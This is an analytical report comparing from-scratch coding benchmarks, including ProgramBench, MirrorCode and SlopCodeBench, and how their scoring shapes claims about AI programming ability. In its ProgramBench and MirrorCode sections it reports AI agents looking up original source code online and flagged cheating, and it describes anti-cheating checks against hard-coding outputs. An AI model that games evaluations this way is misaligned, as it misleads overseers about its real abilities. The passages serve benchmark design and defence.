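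A skeleton gives the agent the names and arguments of all 500 functions, so the agent only has to write about 20 lines for each and make them work together.

In a repository of 500 functions, an interface specification might cover only the 60 that outside code can call. The agent then has to invent the other 440, decide where they belong and keep them consistent.

A requirements document describes behaviour, for example that users can undo any edit. The agent has to work out for itself that this affects all the code that changes a cell. If it discovers this after writing 8,000 lines, it may have to rewrite many of them.

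With only an empty directory and a one-sentence request, the agent could leave out undo altogether, which makes the task easier again.

Automatic grading limits how much a benchmark can leave open, because hidden tests have to call the program through a specified interface. Zhao and colleagues, who built 4,818 from-scratch tasks for training AI systems, handle this by sorting each library's functions by how the tests use them. Their task documents fully describe the functions that the tests call directly, and also cover indirectly used functions that affect observable behaviour. They omit internal functions, which the agent can design as it likes.

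NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench also differ in how an agent can check its work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) notes that an agent on NL2Repo-Bench can compare its code only with the specification, while one on ProgramBench can also run the original program on any input. If a specification is unclear about how to round negative numbers, the second agent can run the program on one and see the result.

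### Zero2Repo's near misses

Zero2Repo rewrites the original tests to use only the public interface. An interface contract fixes the names, arguments and error types, and the agent chooses the architecture. The October 2026 release has 17 tasks in six languages, including a parser for a configuration format, a client for storing large files and a set of navigation filters. The agent has two hours, and a solution counts only if it passes every hidden test.

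GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in OpenAI's agent program Codex, for about $81 in total, or less than $5 per repository. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in the program OpenCode. With only one run per task, 15 successes are compatible with a true success rate from 64 to 99 percent. When the models were run in another agent program, they solved 12 and 11 tasks respectively, although some of that drop may be chance.

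Memorisation does not seem to account for GPT-6 Astra's score. Yang and colleagues deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that models have very likely seen in training. GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved ten of those, but it also solved five of the other six.

Of the 121 graded submissions that failed, 95 passed at least 90 percent of the tests. GPT-6 Astra failed one task despite passing 505 of 507 tests. Another 51 unsuccessful runs were never fully graded, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything. All 172 count as zero, although a repository that fails two tests is much more useful than no repository.

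### NL2Repo-Pro: larger libraries, specified by feature

*NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is a much larger successor to NL2Repo-Bench, and the two papers share some authors. It has 150 tasks, built from real libraries with a median length of 74,000 lines.

| | NL2Repo-Bench, December 2025 | NL2Repo-Pro, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 104 | 150 |
| Median size of the original | between 1,500 and 4,000 lines | 74,000 lines |
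| Programming languages | 1 | 5 |
| Project types | 9 | 14 |
| Specification | One document | An overview and a specification for each feature |

The median project size grew by a factor of between 18 and 49 from NL2Repo-Bench to NL2Repo-Pro, in under a year. *EvoCodeAgent* (2026) reports that projects in the earlier benchmark DevBench average 276 lines in 2.2 files, which would be too trivial to include in NL2Repo-Bench. At least half of the tasks in NL2Repo-Pro exceed the 50,000-line threshold in the Metaculus question. The COCOMO formula for small teams gives an estimate of about 10 person-months of work for 4,000 lines and about 220 for 74,000, though the larger program is outside the range Boehm intended the formula for.

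Larger repositories have been much harder so far. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) tested 13 models on building repositories from scratch. The models' mean score fell from 0.393 on repositories with about six modules to 0.038 on those with about 119. The best model overall was GPT-5.6 Terra, so the study does not cover the newest systems.

But a long library can still be a collection of separate pieces. *From Repositories to Training Environments* measures this with a coupling score:

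C = R / N²

N is the number of functions. R is the number of ordered pairs in which the first function can reach the second through a chain of calls, counting each function as reaching itself. For 200 unconnected postage functions, R is 200 and N² is 40,000, so C = R/N² is 0.005. The researchers revise any task that scores below 0.01, so they would revise a task made of these functions.

The overview in an NL2Repo-Pro specification arranges a library's features in layers, according to which ones depend on others. For a spreadsheet program, cells would come first, then formulas, then charts that use the results. This makes the requirements easier to follow, but it also gives the agent a sensible order of work, and choosing that order is one of the decisions that building from scratch is supposed to test.

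Qi and colleagues also argue that the two usual scoring methods work badly for large libraries. A single pass-or-fail result for the whole task ignores the parts that work, and the percentage of tests passed can overstate how much of the library works.

Suppose a library has ten features with 100 tests each. One agent completes nine features and omits the tenth. Another implements all ten, but each has a bug that makes ten tests fail. Both pass 900 of 1,000 tests and fail the task as a whole, yet the first agent's library has nine usable features and the second agent's may have none. The pass rate is even more misleading when tests are unevenly distributed across features. If 800 of the 1,000 tests check a formula parser, an agent that writes only the parser scores 80 percent.

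Counting complete features would separate these cases, but someone would have to decide where one feature ends and the next begins, and splitting an easy feature into five would raise the score.

### Whether one average covers many kinds of software

NL2Repo-Bench has nine types of project: system tools (24 tasks), data analysis and processing (18), testing (13), utility libraries (11), web development (10), networking (9), machine learning (7), database interaction (7) and batch file processing (5). This range seems to support a broader claim about coding ability than a single type would.

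Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code had an average pass rate of 40.2 percent, but the rate varied widely by type of library. It passed 59.8 percent of the tests for utility libraries, 56.9 percent for web development, 23.4 percent for networking and 19.7 percent for machine learning. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of libraries the researchers chose.

Scores for individual task types are also unreliable. The same model scored 37.3, 44.0 or 56.9 percent on web tasks depending on the agent program, although its overall averages stayed within one point. There are only ten web tasks, so a few good or bad runs can move the score that much.

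The labels also suggest a broader range of software than the tasks cover. "Database interaction" means libraries that access a database, which are much easier to write than a database engine. Every task is a Python library with an automated test suite, and none of the nine types is dedicated to compilers, operating systems, games, mobile apps or software that controls machinery.

Ease of grading explains part of this pattern. *From Repositories to Training Environments* collects 10,159 from-scratch tasks in 17 domains, but excludes projects that need external services, outbound network access, a graphical interface or special hardware. These exclusions are sensible for a test that has to run unattended, but they also remove most of the programs that people use directly. Adding more domains under the same rules would still leave those programs out.

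NL2Repo-Pro covers more programming languages than NL2Repo-Bench, which is useful because results in one language may not carry over to another. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) found substantial differences between languages for functions, files and whole repositories. NL2Repo-Pro's 150 tasks are spread across 14 project types and five languages, so each combination has about two tasks on average. The full set is large enough to estimate how well an AI system writes libraries like those in the benchmark, but two tasks are far too few to tell whether it can write networking libraries in one particular language.

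An average score can support the claim that AI can rebuild most libraries of this kind, if the pass rule is strict enough. The claim that AI can write every kind of software depends on the type it handles worst, since a system could average 90 percent while failing one type completely. In Zero2Repo, for example, no system solved the navigation filters task, which requires some specialist mathematics. Reporting the score and number of tasks for each type would let readers check both claims.

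### SlopCodeBench and software that has to change

All of these benchmarks end when the agent delivers its code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to keep extending its own code to meet a new specification in each round. It has 36 problems with three to eight rounds each, for a total of 196 rounds. The agent starts each round without a record of the previous conversation, so it has to rely on what it finds in the code.

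In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later rounds add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds its first version around the details of Python can pass the first round, but it will have to rewrite much of the tool later. A benchmark with a single round would give it the same score as an agent that had planned for other languages.

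The case for treating software that must keep changing as a separate category is that some of a design's quality becomes visible only when requirements change. If a benchmark supplies human-written code for each new round, the agent never has to work with the results of its own bad decisions. Brooks's definition of a programming product also supports this distinction, since it requires that anybody can repair and extend the program.

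Orlanski and colleagues measure two ways in which code gets worse. Structural erosion is the concentration of complexity in a few complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(source lines)

Erosion is the share of the program's mass in functions with a complexity above 10. The postage function has a complexity of 4 and six source lines, so its mass is 4 × √6, or about 9.8. Ten such functions have a total mass of 98. If the program also has one 100-line function with a complexity of 30, that function's mass is 300, and erosion is 300/398, or 75 percent. Splitting the long function into five with a complexity of about 7 each would reduce erosion to zero, even though the program would still have the same branches.

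Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as building a list by hand where a standard function would do.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8 percent of the rounds. Each round includes the tests from all earlier rounds, so an uncorrected mistake in round two also counts against round five. Without the earlier tests, its score was 28.1 percent, and it passed the tests of core behaviour in 66.8 percent of rounds. The researchers had removed problems that leading agents could solve in a single attempt, which lowers these scores. GPT-5.5 is also older than the models that did best on Zero2Repo.

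The code usually got worse as it grew. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python repositories and up to 30 commits from each repository's history.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

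Hobby projects with under 100 stars had about the same erosion as famous ones, so the difference between agents and humans is not just due to comparing agents with the best human teams. The reported rates of decline are harder to interpret. Erosion grew five times as much per agent round as per sampled human commit, but a round adds a whole feature, while a commit may change one line.

It is also unclear how much the bad code contributed to the failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of wasteful habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. If untidy code were the main obstacle, the model should have passed more rounds, but its score fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. The instructions may have distracted it from the requirements. Or untidy code may mainly harm the people who later have to read it, which the benchmark's automatic tests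 don't measure.

A line count can also include a lot of padding. At the average verbosity rates in the table, 10,000 lines from an agent contain about 4,400 duplicated or wasteful lines, compared with about 1,900 in the same number of lines from a human repository.

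## ProgramBench: rebuilding programs from 212 to 2.7 million lines

Writing a specification for a whole program takes a lot of work, and the specification always leaves something out. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the specification with a working copy of the program. The AI system can run this copy but can't see its code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The researchers, most of them at Meta, published 200 such tasks in May 2026.

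### How a repository becomes a task

1. The researchers look for open-source projects that produce a standalone executable, mostly in compiled languages such as C, Go and Rust.
2. A coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out how to compile the project.
3. The agent reads the source code, runs the program on many inputs and turns the results into tests. It also tracks which lines of the source code the tests run, and writes more tests for the rest.
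4. The researchers discard any test that the original program does not pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passes.
5. They put the executable and its usage documentation in a fresh container, without the source code or the project's history. The file permissions allow the agent to run the executable but not to read it, which rules out decompiling.
6. The AI system under test writes source code and a build script, in any programming language and without internet access.
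7. Hidden tests run the new program and compare its printed output, exit codes and changes to files with those of the original.

One test for the compression tool zstd compresses random data and checks that the program accepts the archive as intact. It then changes one byte and checks that the program reports an error. The test doesn't depend on how the code is organised, so a correct solution can't fail because of a function's name, as happened with `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified.

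ProgramBench bans internet access because agents in early trials looked up the original code, sometimes through a package manager. In a separate experiment with internet access, a panel of nine AI judges flagged possible cheating in 36 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks and about 20 percent for two other models. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, which was another reason for the ban.

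A model may still remember the original program from its training data. To test this, ProgramBench ran an experiment that required solutions in a different language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose for all three GPT models and stayed about the same for the rest. If the models had simply been reciting code, all the scores would probably have fallen. But a model can translate code it remembers, so the experiment doesn't rule out memorisation.

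### Averaging over very different programs

ProgramBench requires each project to have an executable, but the project can be any size and doesn't need tests of its own. The benchmark excludes programs that need the internet, such as a Wikipedia reader.

| | Minimum | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 212 | 8,635 | 2,701,283 |
| Code files | 1 | 50 | 5,342 |
| Contributors | 1 | 22 | 422 |
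| Commits | 13 | 646 | 145,991 |
| Age in years | 0.3 | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| Hidden tests | 224 | 770 | 14,645 |

The longest program has nearly 13,000 times as many lines as the shortest. The COCOMO formula for small teams gives about two weeks of work for the shortest program, at 212 lines, and 23 person-months for the median program. At least half of the tasks fall below the 10,000-line threshold from the bets.

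Some of these figures are poor guides to how much work a program took. 7-Zip, a compression program first released in 1999, has only 13 commits, probably because its author uploads whole releases instead of individual changes. Dependencies also inflate some of the line counts. The PHP interpreter has 1.97 million lines in one of the paper's counts and 278,000 in another that leaves out dependencies.

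The programs fall into 14 categories. They include 31 text-processing tools, 18 code checkers and formatters, 12 games and demonstrations, 7 database tools, and 6 language interpreters and similar programs. All of the programs run in a terminal, so the results provide little evidence about AI's ability to build mobile apps or graphical software.

An average over this collection gives a 212-line tool the same weight as the PHP interpreter. An AI system that perfectly rebuilds the 100 shortest programs and fails every test on the others would average 50 percent. A system that passes half the tests on every program would get the same average, even though it completes no programs and makes some progress on the large ones.

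Yang and colleagues therefore also report results by difficulty, which they calculate from a program's size and the number of outside packages it needs to run:

difficulty = log₁₀(lines) + log₁₀(1 + packages) − 2

For the 212-line program, which needs three packages, this gives 2.33 + 0.60 − 2 = 0.93. Scores below 2 count as easy and scores of 4 or more as hard. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models in the first round, had these results:

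| Difficulty | Tasks | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28 | 73.8% |
| Medium | 143 | 52.1% |
| Hard | 29 | 25.0% |

Its overall average of 51.2 percent mostly reflects the medium group, which includes any program of 10,000 to just under a million lines that needs no outside packages.

All nine models in the first round did worse as difficulty rose. This pattern is clearer than the one Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues found for short programming tasks, where complexity predicted failure on only one of four benchmarks. Size seems to predict difficulty better for whole programs, at least over a range this wide.

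### From no complete rebuilds to 38

In May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on six programs (3 percent of the tasks). Each attempt could take up to 1,000 steps and six hours, but Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls and $3.81 per attempt.

The agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1 percent of runs, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not restrict them. But the median run passed only 32 percent of its tests, which means agents usually stopped with most of the behaviour wrong or missing. GPT 5.4 averaged 16 calls per task. More calls might have helped, although Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 475 calls and $27.09 per task, scored slightly lower on average than Claude Opus 4.7.

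According to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with lead author John Yang, GPT 5.5 completed the first full rebuild about a week after publication. The program was cmatrix, which fills the terminal with falling characters like those in the film *The Matrix*. Yang called cmatrix one of the easiest tasks. He guessed that a model would fully solve 80 percent of the benchmark in a year to a year and a half.

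By 19 November, the best model had solved 19 percent. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) lists results for 67 model versions and settings, with the same agent program and limits as in May. These five have the highest average share of tests passed:

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with at least 95% passed | Tasks with all tests passed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87.8% | 127 | 38 | $46.82 |
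| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.0% | 130 | 37 | $42.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% | 100 | 11 | $11.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.3% | 92 | 6 | $2.87 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.7% | 82 | 5 | $17.66 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 19 percent on complete rebuilds, 64 percent on near-complete rebuilds and 88 percent on the average share of tests passed. The best average share in May was 52 percent.

We can't tell from the 19 percent how large the solved programs are. All 38 could be shorter than the median of 8,635 lines, or some could be far longer. Someone who wants to know whether AI can rebuild a program of 50,000 lines needs the results for individual tasks.

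Small differences in the table of complete rebuilds mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved no tasks in the original study and one when Vals AI tested it, so a lead of 38 to 37 is no evidence that one model is better. One of the lower scores may also belong to a different model than the one listed. Vals AI lists Claude Fable 5, an older version, at 2 percent, but a chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives it a fallback rate of 100 percent on ProgramBench, because Anthropic's safety filters were flagging requests and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

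### The chance of passing 770 tests

Much of the gap between 88 and 19 percent comes from the number of tests. If a program has probability p of passing each of n tests, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing them all is:

P = pⁿ

| Chance of passing each test | 224 tests (minimum) | 770 tests (median) | 14,645 tests (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
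| 99.9% | 80% | 46% | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 99.99% | 98% | 93% | 23% |

A program with a 99 percent chance of passing each of 770 tests fails about eight on average and almost never passes them all. At 99.9 percent, it fails less than one test on average and passes them all 46 percent of the time.

Real tests are not independent because many of them rely on the same code. If a spreadsheet program prints negative numbers in the wrong format, every test with a negative number in its output fails. Fixing that mistake may make all of those tests pass.

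This makes full passes more likely than the table suggests. Suppose the 770 tests form 77 groups of ten, and the tests in each group always pass or fail together. If each group independently has a 99 percent chance of passing, the chance of a full pass is 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 percent. The average share of tests passed is still 99 percent, but a full pass is about a thousand times more likely than with independent tests.

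The calculation still shows why a strict pass rule magnifies small differences in reliability. GPT-6 Astra's average is 2.4 points below Claude Fable 5.2's, but it has fewer than a third as many complete rebuilds. The calculation also shows that two equally reliable programs can have very different chances of a full pass if one has 224 tests and the other has 14,645.

Under both the full-pass rule and the 95 percent rule, a trivial failure counts as much as a serious one. A program with 770 tests can fail any 38 of them and still meet the 95 percent rule.

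*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique of the benchmark, proposes giving important tests more weight, but someone would have to rank nearly 249,000 tests by importance. Weighting is feasible in ExpertCrowd-SWE because engineers wrote its criteria for only 100 tasks.

### Shorter programs in fewer files

Yang and colleagues compared the rebuilt programs with the originals, using the 207 first-round runs that passed at least 75 percent of their tests.

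| | Rebuilt programs | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines of code | 1,173 | 3,068 |
| Median code files | 3 | 15 |
| Median directory depth | 1 | 2 |

About 85 percent of the rebuilt programs were shorter than the originals. They also had fewer functions, which were usually longer. Claude Opus 4.7's programs had a median of 39 functions, compared with 133 in the originals.

There are several possible reasons for the difference in length:

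- A program that passes 75 percent of the tests may lack whole features.
- Models wrote 36 percent of all their solutions in Python, which usually needs fewer lines than the languages of the originals.
- An original may contain code that the tests never need, for example to support other operating systems.

The models may also have found more compact ways to do the same work, but the medians can't separate this from the other reasons.

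Whatever the cause, the length of an AI system's code is a poor measure of what it has built, and can make the achievement look smaller or larger than it is. The median original program is above the 2,000-line threshold in Zoellner's question on Manifold, while the median rebuilt program is below it. The COCOMO formula gives about eight person-months for the original's length and three for the rebuilt program's, although the two programs do much the same thing. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, padding made the agents' programs longer.

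The length of the reference program is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the AI system's style. But it can exaggerate how much of the program the tests check. The hidden tests run 62 percent of the lines in the PHP interpreter, 47 percent in FFmpeg (a tool for converting audio and video), and only 13 percent in Doxygen (which generates documentation from source code). A rebuilt Doxygen could pass every test while lacking most of the original's features. Coverage is much higher for most programs, with a median of 86 percent in the sample measured.

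The preference for a few large files is harder to judge, because three files may be a sensible way to organise 1,173 lines. ProgramBench leaves all the programming in the large to the agent, which makes it a more open task than NL2Repo-Bench, but its tests check only the program's behaviour, not the structure of its code.

The tests also don't measure speed or memory use. ProgramBench acknowledges that a rebuilt program could match the original's output while running orders of magnitude slower. That hardly matters for a calendar, but people choose zstd largely because it is fast, so a slow copy that passed the tests would not be a useful replacement.

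### Whether running a program is enough to specify it

Soon after the release, critics objected that usage documents contain far too little information to rebuild a program like FFmpeg. One critic opened the files for the FFmpeg task and found a short introduction that referred readers to online documentation, which the agent can't reach. Even a complete user manual would leave out most of what a programmer needs to write a video decoder. On this view, the early scores of zero showed that the task was unreasonable and revealed little about AI.

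Yang and colleagues reply that the executable is the specification, because the agent can run any command a test runs and see the expected output. The tests also have to give the same result every time, so the agent never needs to match random output. When the tests use images, recordings or unusual file formats, the agent generally gets those files too.

But the agent can learn only from the commands it thinks to run. The agent that wrote the tests had the source code and could see every branch, while the agent under test has to guess which inputs matter. In an extreme case, a program might behave normally unless someone types one secret word. The agent could in principle observe that behaviour, but programming skill would not help it find the word.

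*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives an example from seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. The hidden tests use two subcommands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention, including `kfreq`, which counts short subsequences. Trying every five-letter name would take up to 11.9 million attempts, or about 550 per second for the whole six hours.

This example contradicts the researchers' audit, which found no test that uses an undocumented flag or subcommand in any of the 200 tasks. If it is right, the audit missed at least one case. An agent could then get full marks on seqtk only by making a lucky guess or remembering the program from its training data. One example doesn't show how common the problem is.

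Yang and colleagues accept that some behaviour is hard to find, and consider this part of the challenge. In the interview, Yang said that the benchmark tests curiosity as well as programming. Curiosity is reasonable to test, since developers often have to work out what an undocumented system does. But testing both makes a failure ambiguous, because the agent may have been unable to write the code or may not have discovered that it was needed.

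Later results show that ProgramBench as a whole is not impossible. Claude Fable 5.2 has fully rebuilt 38 programs and passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 127. The critics may still be right about the largest programs. Nobody knows how many of the 200 tasks an ideal programmer could complete under the same conditions, and the researchers did not test any people. They guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, weeks or even months. People would probably score close to zero under the six-hour limit, so the zeros in May did not show that the models were worse than people.

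A reader of the critique also complained that one task had 79 tests, about a tenth of its total, that the original program itself fails. These tests are excluded from scoring, so they can't lower anyone's result. They show that the agent writing the tests made mistakes, which the filter then removed.

MirrorCode, a smaller benchmark with the same basic task, uses programs that its designers checked by hand for fairness.

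### What ProgramBench Vetted changes

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* keeps the original idea but has only 50 tasks, each checked much more thoroughly. People choose the programs, and AI agents look for faults in the compiled program, the agent's working environment and the tests. Other agents repair the faults they can, and the task goes through the same checks again. Some agents also try to cheat, to see whether a system could get marks without doing the work. Human reviewers handle unclear cases and make the final decision on each task.

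Five leading models write the tests in up to 15 independent attempts, which should cover more behaviour than one agent would. Many of the tests overlap, so Vetto removes duplicates that check the same behaviour.

Removing duplicate tests affects the average share of tests passed more than the chance of a full pass. In the spreadsheet example with 77 groups of ten tests, keeping one test from each group leaves the chance of a full pass at 46 percent, because the other nine never gave a different result. But if 300 of the 770 tests check the same date format, one mistake in that format lowers the share of tests passed by 39 percentage points. Without the duplicates, it lowers the share about as much as any other mistake.

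These changes address duplicate tests, unfair tests and cheating more directly than they address the objection about FFmpeg. The agent still gets an executable and documentation that describes only part of its behaviour, and has to discover the rest by running the program. An hour of careful experiments might reveal nearly everything about a small text tool, but even a fair and well-checked test of a video converter with hundreds of formats may require more exploration than six hours allow.

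## MirrorCode: programs that would take a person weeks, and why its headline differs from ProgramBench's

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 fully rebuilt none of ProgramBench's 200 programs. In June, the same model had a solve rate of 56 percent on MirrorCode, a benchmark with the same basic task and the same rule that every test must pass. Either result alone would give a very misleading idea of what AI could build in mid-2026.

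MirrorCode comes from Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems complete long tasks without help. In April, Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results in *MirrorCode* as "evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the full version's 25 reference programs include Unix utilities (small command-line tools), data tools, bioinformatics software, interpreters, code analysers, and programs for cryptography and compression.

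### How an agent rebuilds a program

As in ProgramBench, the agent has documentation and can run the original program but not read its code. It also gets example inputs and, unlike in ProgramBench, most of the tests. Epoch AI took some tests from the programs' own test suites and from real-world data, and generated others with the help of language models. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent has a tool that scores its code on the visible tests, and it can keep working after seeing the score.

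The agent has to write in an assigned programming language and can't download third-party libraries, so a solution can't just connect existing packages. That removes one of the disputes about Marcus's 10,000-line criterion.

The new program passes a test only if everything it prints, including error messages, is identical to the original's output, so one missing space fails the test. The calendar program `cal` has 1,365 such tests.

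If all the tests were visible, an agent could store the expected outputs and look them up, which is the kind of hard-coding that Stein and colleagues filtered out. Epoch AI therefore holds out some of the tests, 34 percent on average. It also copies the agent's code to a separate environment for scoring, without the original program, so a solution that calls the original fails. As a further check, the designers told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded.

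With this split, the agent gets a warning about nearly every serious mistake. A mistake goes unnoticed only if all the tests it breaks are held out. If the designers hold out 34 percent of the tests at random, the chance of that for a mistake that breaks k tests is 0.34ᵏ:

| Tests that the mistake breaks | Chance that all of them are held out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | about 1 in 48,000 |

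An agent that keeps working until it passes every visible test will therefore have found almost all of its mistakes that affect many tests, and its remaining failures should mostly involve rare cases. Visible tests are less help in other benchmarks. In *SpecBench* (2026), a 10,000-line spreadsheet engine has 34 visible tests and 90 held-out ones. Since 73 percent are held out, a mistake that breaks two tests has about a 53 percent chance of breaking no visible test.

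### gotree and one failed test in 2,001

MirrorCode's best-known result is a rebuild of gotree, a toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands for reading and changing phylogenetic trees. These trees describe how species or viruses descend from common ancestors. In a common text format, `((human,chimpanzee),gorilla);` means that humans and chimpanzees are more closely related to each other than to gorillas.

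Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $15,000 a month, the engineer would cost about $7,000 to $59,000.

The rebuilt program passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so under MirrorCode's rule the task is unsolved. Epoch AI acknowledges this in a footnote but says in the main text that the model "solved" the task. In the full results, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 466*, 17 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99 percent. The benchmark's showpiece, gotree, must be one of those four, so it is among the eight programs that no AI system had fully rebuilt.

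The single failed test seems unlikely to reflect a fundamental flaw in the solution, although Yang and colleagues warn that one failure can imply this. The test checks an edge case in a niche command for manipulating date annotations. The best-scoring rebuilds all appear to have failed the same test, which suggests an odd behaviour that is hard to discover rather than a random slip. But a researcher who uses dated trees to trace an outbreak may depend on that command.

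A program can also match the original without being correct. If gotree has a bug, an agent has to copy the bug to pass any test that triggers it. A perfect MirrorCode score would therefore not show that a program meets Marcus's demand for bug-free code, and a corrected version of gotree could fail MirrorCode.

"A near-complete rebuild that passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests" describes the result accurately, while "solved" is too strong and "failed" is misleading. The result doesn't depend on one lucky run, since both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree to this standard in several programming languages, for $100 to $400.

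### Whether gotree is one program or forty

Gotree's 16,000 lines and 40 commands work out to 400 lines per command, and the true average must be lower because some code is shared. One participant in an online discussion suspected that gotree was more like a set of small programs than one large one. A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) made the same objection to the whole benchmark, arguing that its programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little architecture, which an AI system can split into pieces of the size it handles well.

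Epoch AI's answer is that an agent without the source code has to devise a structure for the whole program, because it can't translate the code piece by piece. Every gotree command has to read a tree from text and hold it in memory, and many have to write it out again. Suppose a user removes the chimpanzee from the tree above. The branching point between humans and chimpanzees then joins only two branches, so the program has to delete that point and add the two lengths together. If the shared code stores branch lengths with too few digits, this command and every other command that prints lengths will print slightly wrong numbers.

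That makes gotree more demanding than 200 unconnected postage functions. But such a toolkit is still simpler than its length suggests, because each command mainly has to work with the shared code and rarely with the other commands. With 40 commands, that means 40 connections, compared with 780 pairs to get right if every command could affect every other. A spreadsheet program is closer to having every feature affect every other, since undo has to work with sorting, formulas, charts and almost everything else.

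The objection is much weaker for pkl, Apple's configuration language, which Claude Opus 4.7 also rebuilt. Its code is 61,000 lines long. An interpreter has to handle whatever users write, including combinations of features that no test author thought of, so its parts can't be written separately.

A program that is easy to divide can still be very hard to rebuild completely. The AI systems struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. The full version has several hundred checks, many of them independent. An agent could write most of these separately, but under an all-tests rule it has to get every one right.

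Another critic in the same discussion argued that gotree requires some knowledge of biology but only ordinary programming, while a database engine like SQLite requires a professional command of the language C. The other two programs that gave AI systems particular trouble were mailauth, which checks whether an email really comes from its stated sender, and a subset of the mathematics package Giac. Both depend on specialist rules that are hard to work out from examples, which fits the idea that expertise matters. But two programs are too few to establish a pattern, and the failures could have other causes.

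### The estimate of 2 to 17 weeks

The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of how long a person would take is more than eight times the lower end. Part of the range may reflect who does the work, since a general programmer would have to learn the tree formats that a bioinformatician already knows.

The COCOMO formula for small teams on familiar work gives a far higher figure for 16,000 lines:

2.4 × 16^1.05 ≈ 44 person-months

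That is about 190 weeks, or 11 to 95 times Epoch AI's estimate. But the two figures are for different jobs, and some of the difference is easy to explain.

The COCOMO estimate of 44 person-months includes time for tests and documentation, but someone rebuilding gotree already has the user documentation and most of the tests. Counting only coding and unit testing, which Boehm puts at 40 percent of the total, would reduce the estimate to about 18 person-months.

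The rebuilt program may also be shorter than the original. In ProgramBench, the median rebuilt program had 38 percent as many lines as the median original, although many of the rebuilds were incomplete. At that ratio, gotree would take about 6,100 lines, for which COCOMO gives 16 person-months. Coding and unit testing would account for 6.4 of those months, or about 28 weeks. That is less than twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range, and the basic COCOMO formula is often off by more than that.

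Better tools since 1981 could account for the rest of the gap to 17 weeks. Access to the original program could too, because a developer who is unsure what a command should do can run it there and find out in seconds.

The lower end is much harder to believe. An engineer would have to write 1,600 lines a day to produce 16,000 lines in two working weeks. Even the shorter version would take 610 lines a day, and its output would have to match the original's exactly. That might be possible if most of the commands followed one simple pattern, but it would be very fast work. "Several weeks to a few months" seems a safer description of the task than "2 to 17 weeks", which implies too much precision.

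### First scores, size buckets and the leaderboard

In the first full results, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56 percent, GPT-5.5 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32 percent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode...*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent, solving only simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

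MirrorCode sorts its 25 programs by size, with ten in Small and 15 in Medium or Large. This mix has a large effect on the overall score. If each program counts equally and a model always rebuilds the ten small ones, a score of 56 percent means it rebuilt the equivalent of 14 programs, including only four of the 15 larger ones, or 27 percent.

The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks, which seems to conflict with the rebuild of pkl. Either pkl is classed as Medium despite its 61,000 lines, or "rebuilt" again means slightly less than 100 percent.

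Line counts are a poor guide to the work in some of these tasks. Clark lists qsv_select, which selects and reorders the columns of a table, at 87,000 lines. That is far more code than the job needs, so the figure almost certainly covers all of qsv, a large toolkit in which `select` is one command among many. An agent that rebuilt this command would have reproduced only a small part of that codebase, but the 87,000 figure could easily end up in a headline.

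There is no standard set of size bands. *SpecBench* classifies programs under 10,000 lines as short, those from 10,000 to 25,000 as medium, and longer ones as long. On that scale, gotree and the spreadsheet engine would both be medium, though the spreadsheet engine is only just long enough.

Later scores on Epoch AI's leaderboard are not comparable with the 56 percent, because the leaderboard uses a different set of tasks and a different budget:

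| | Original results | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
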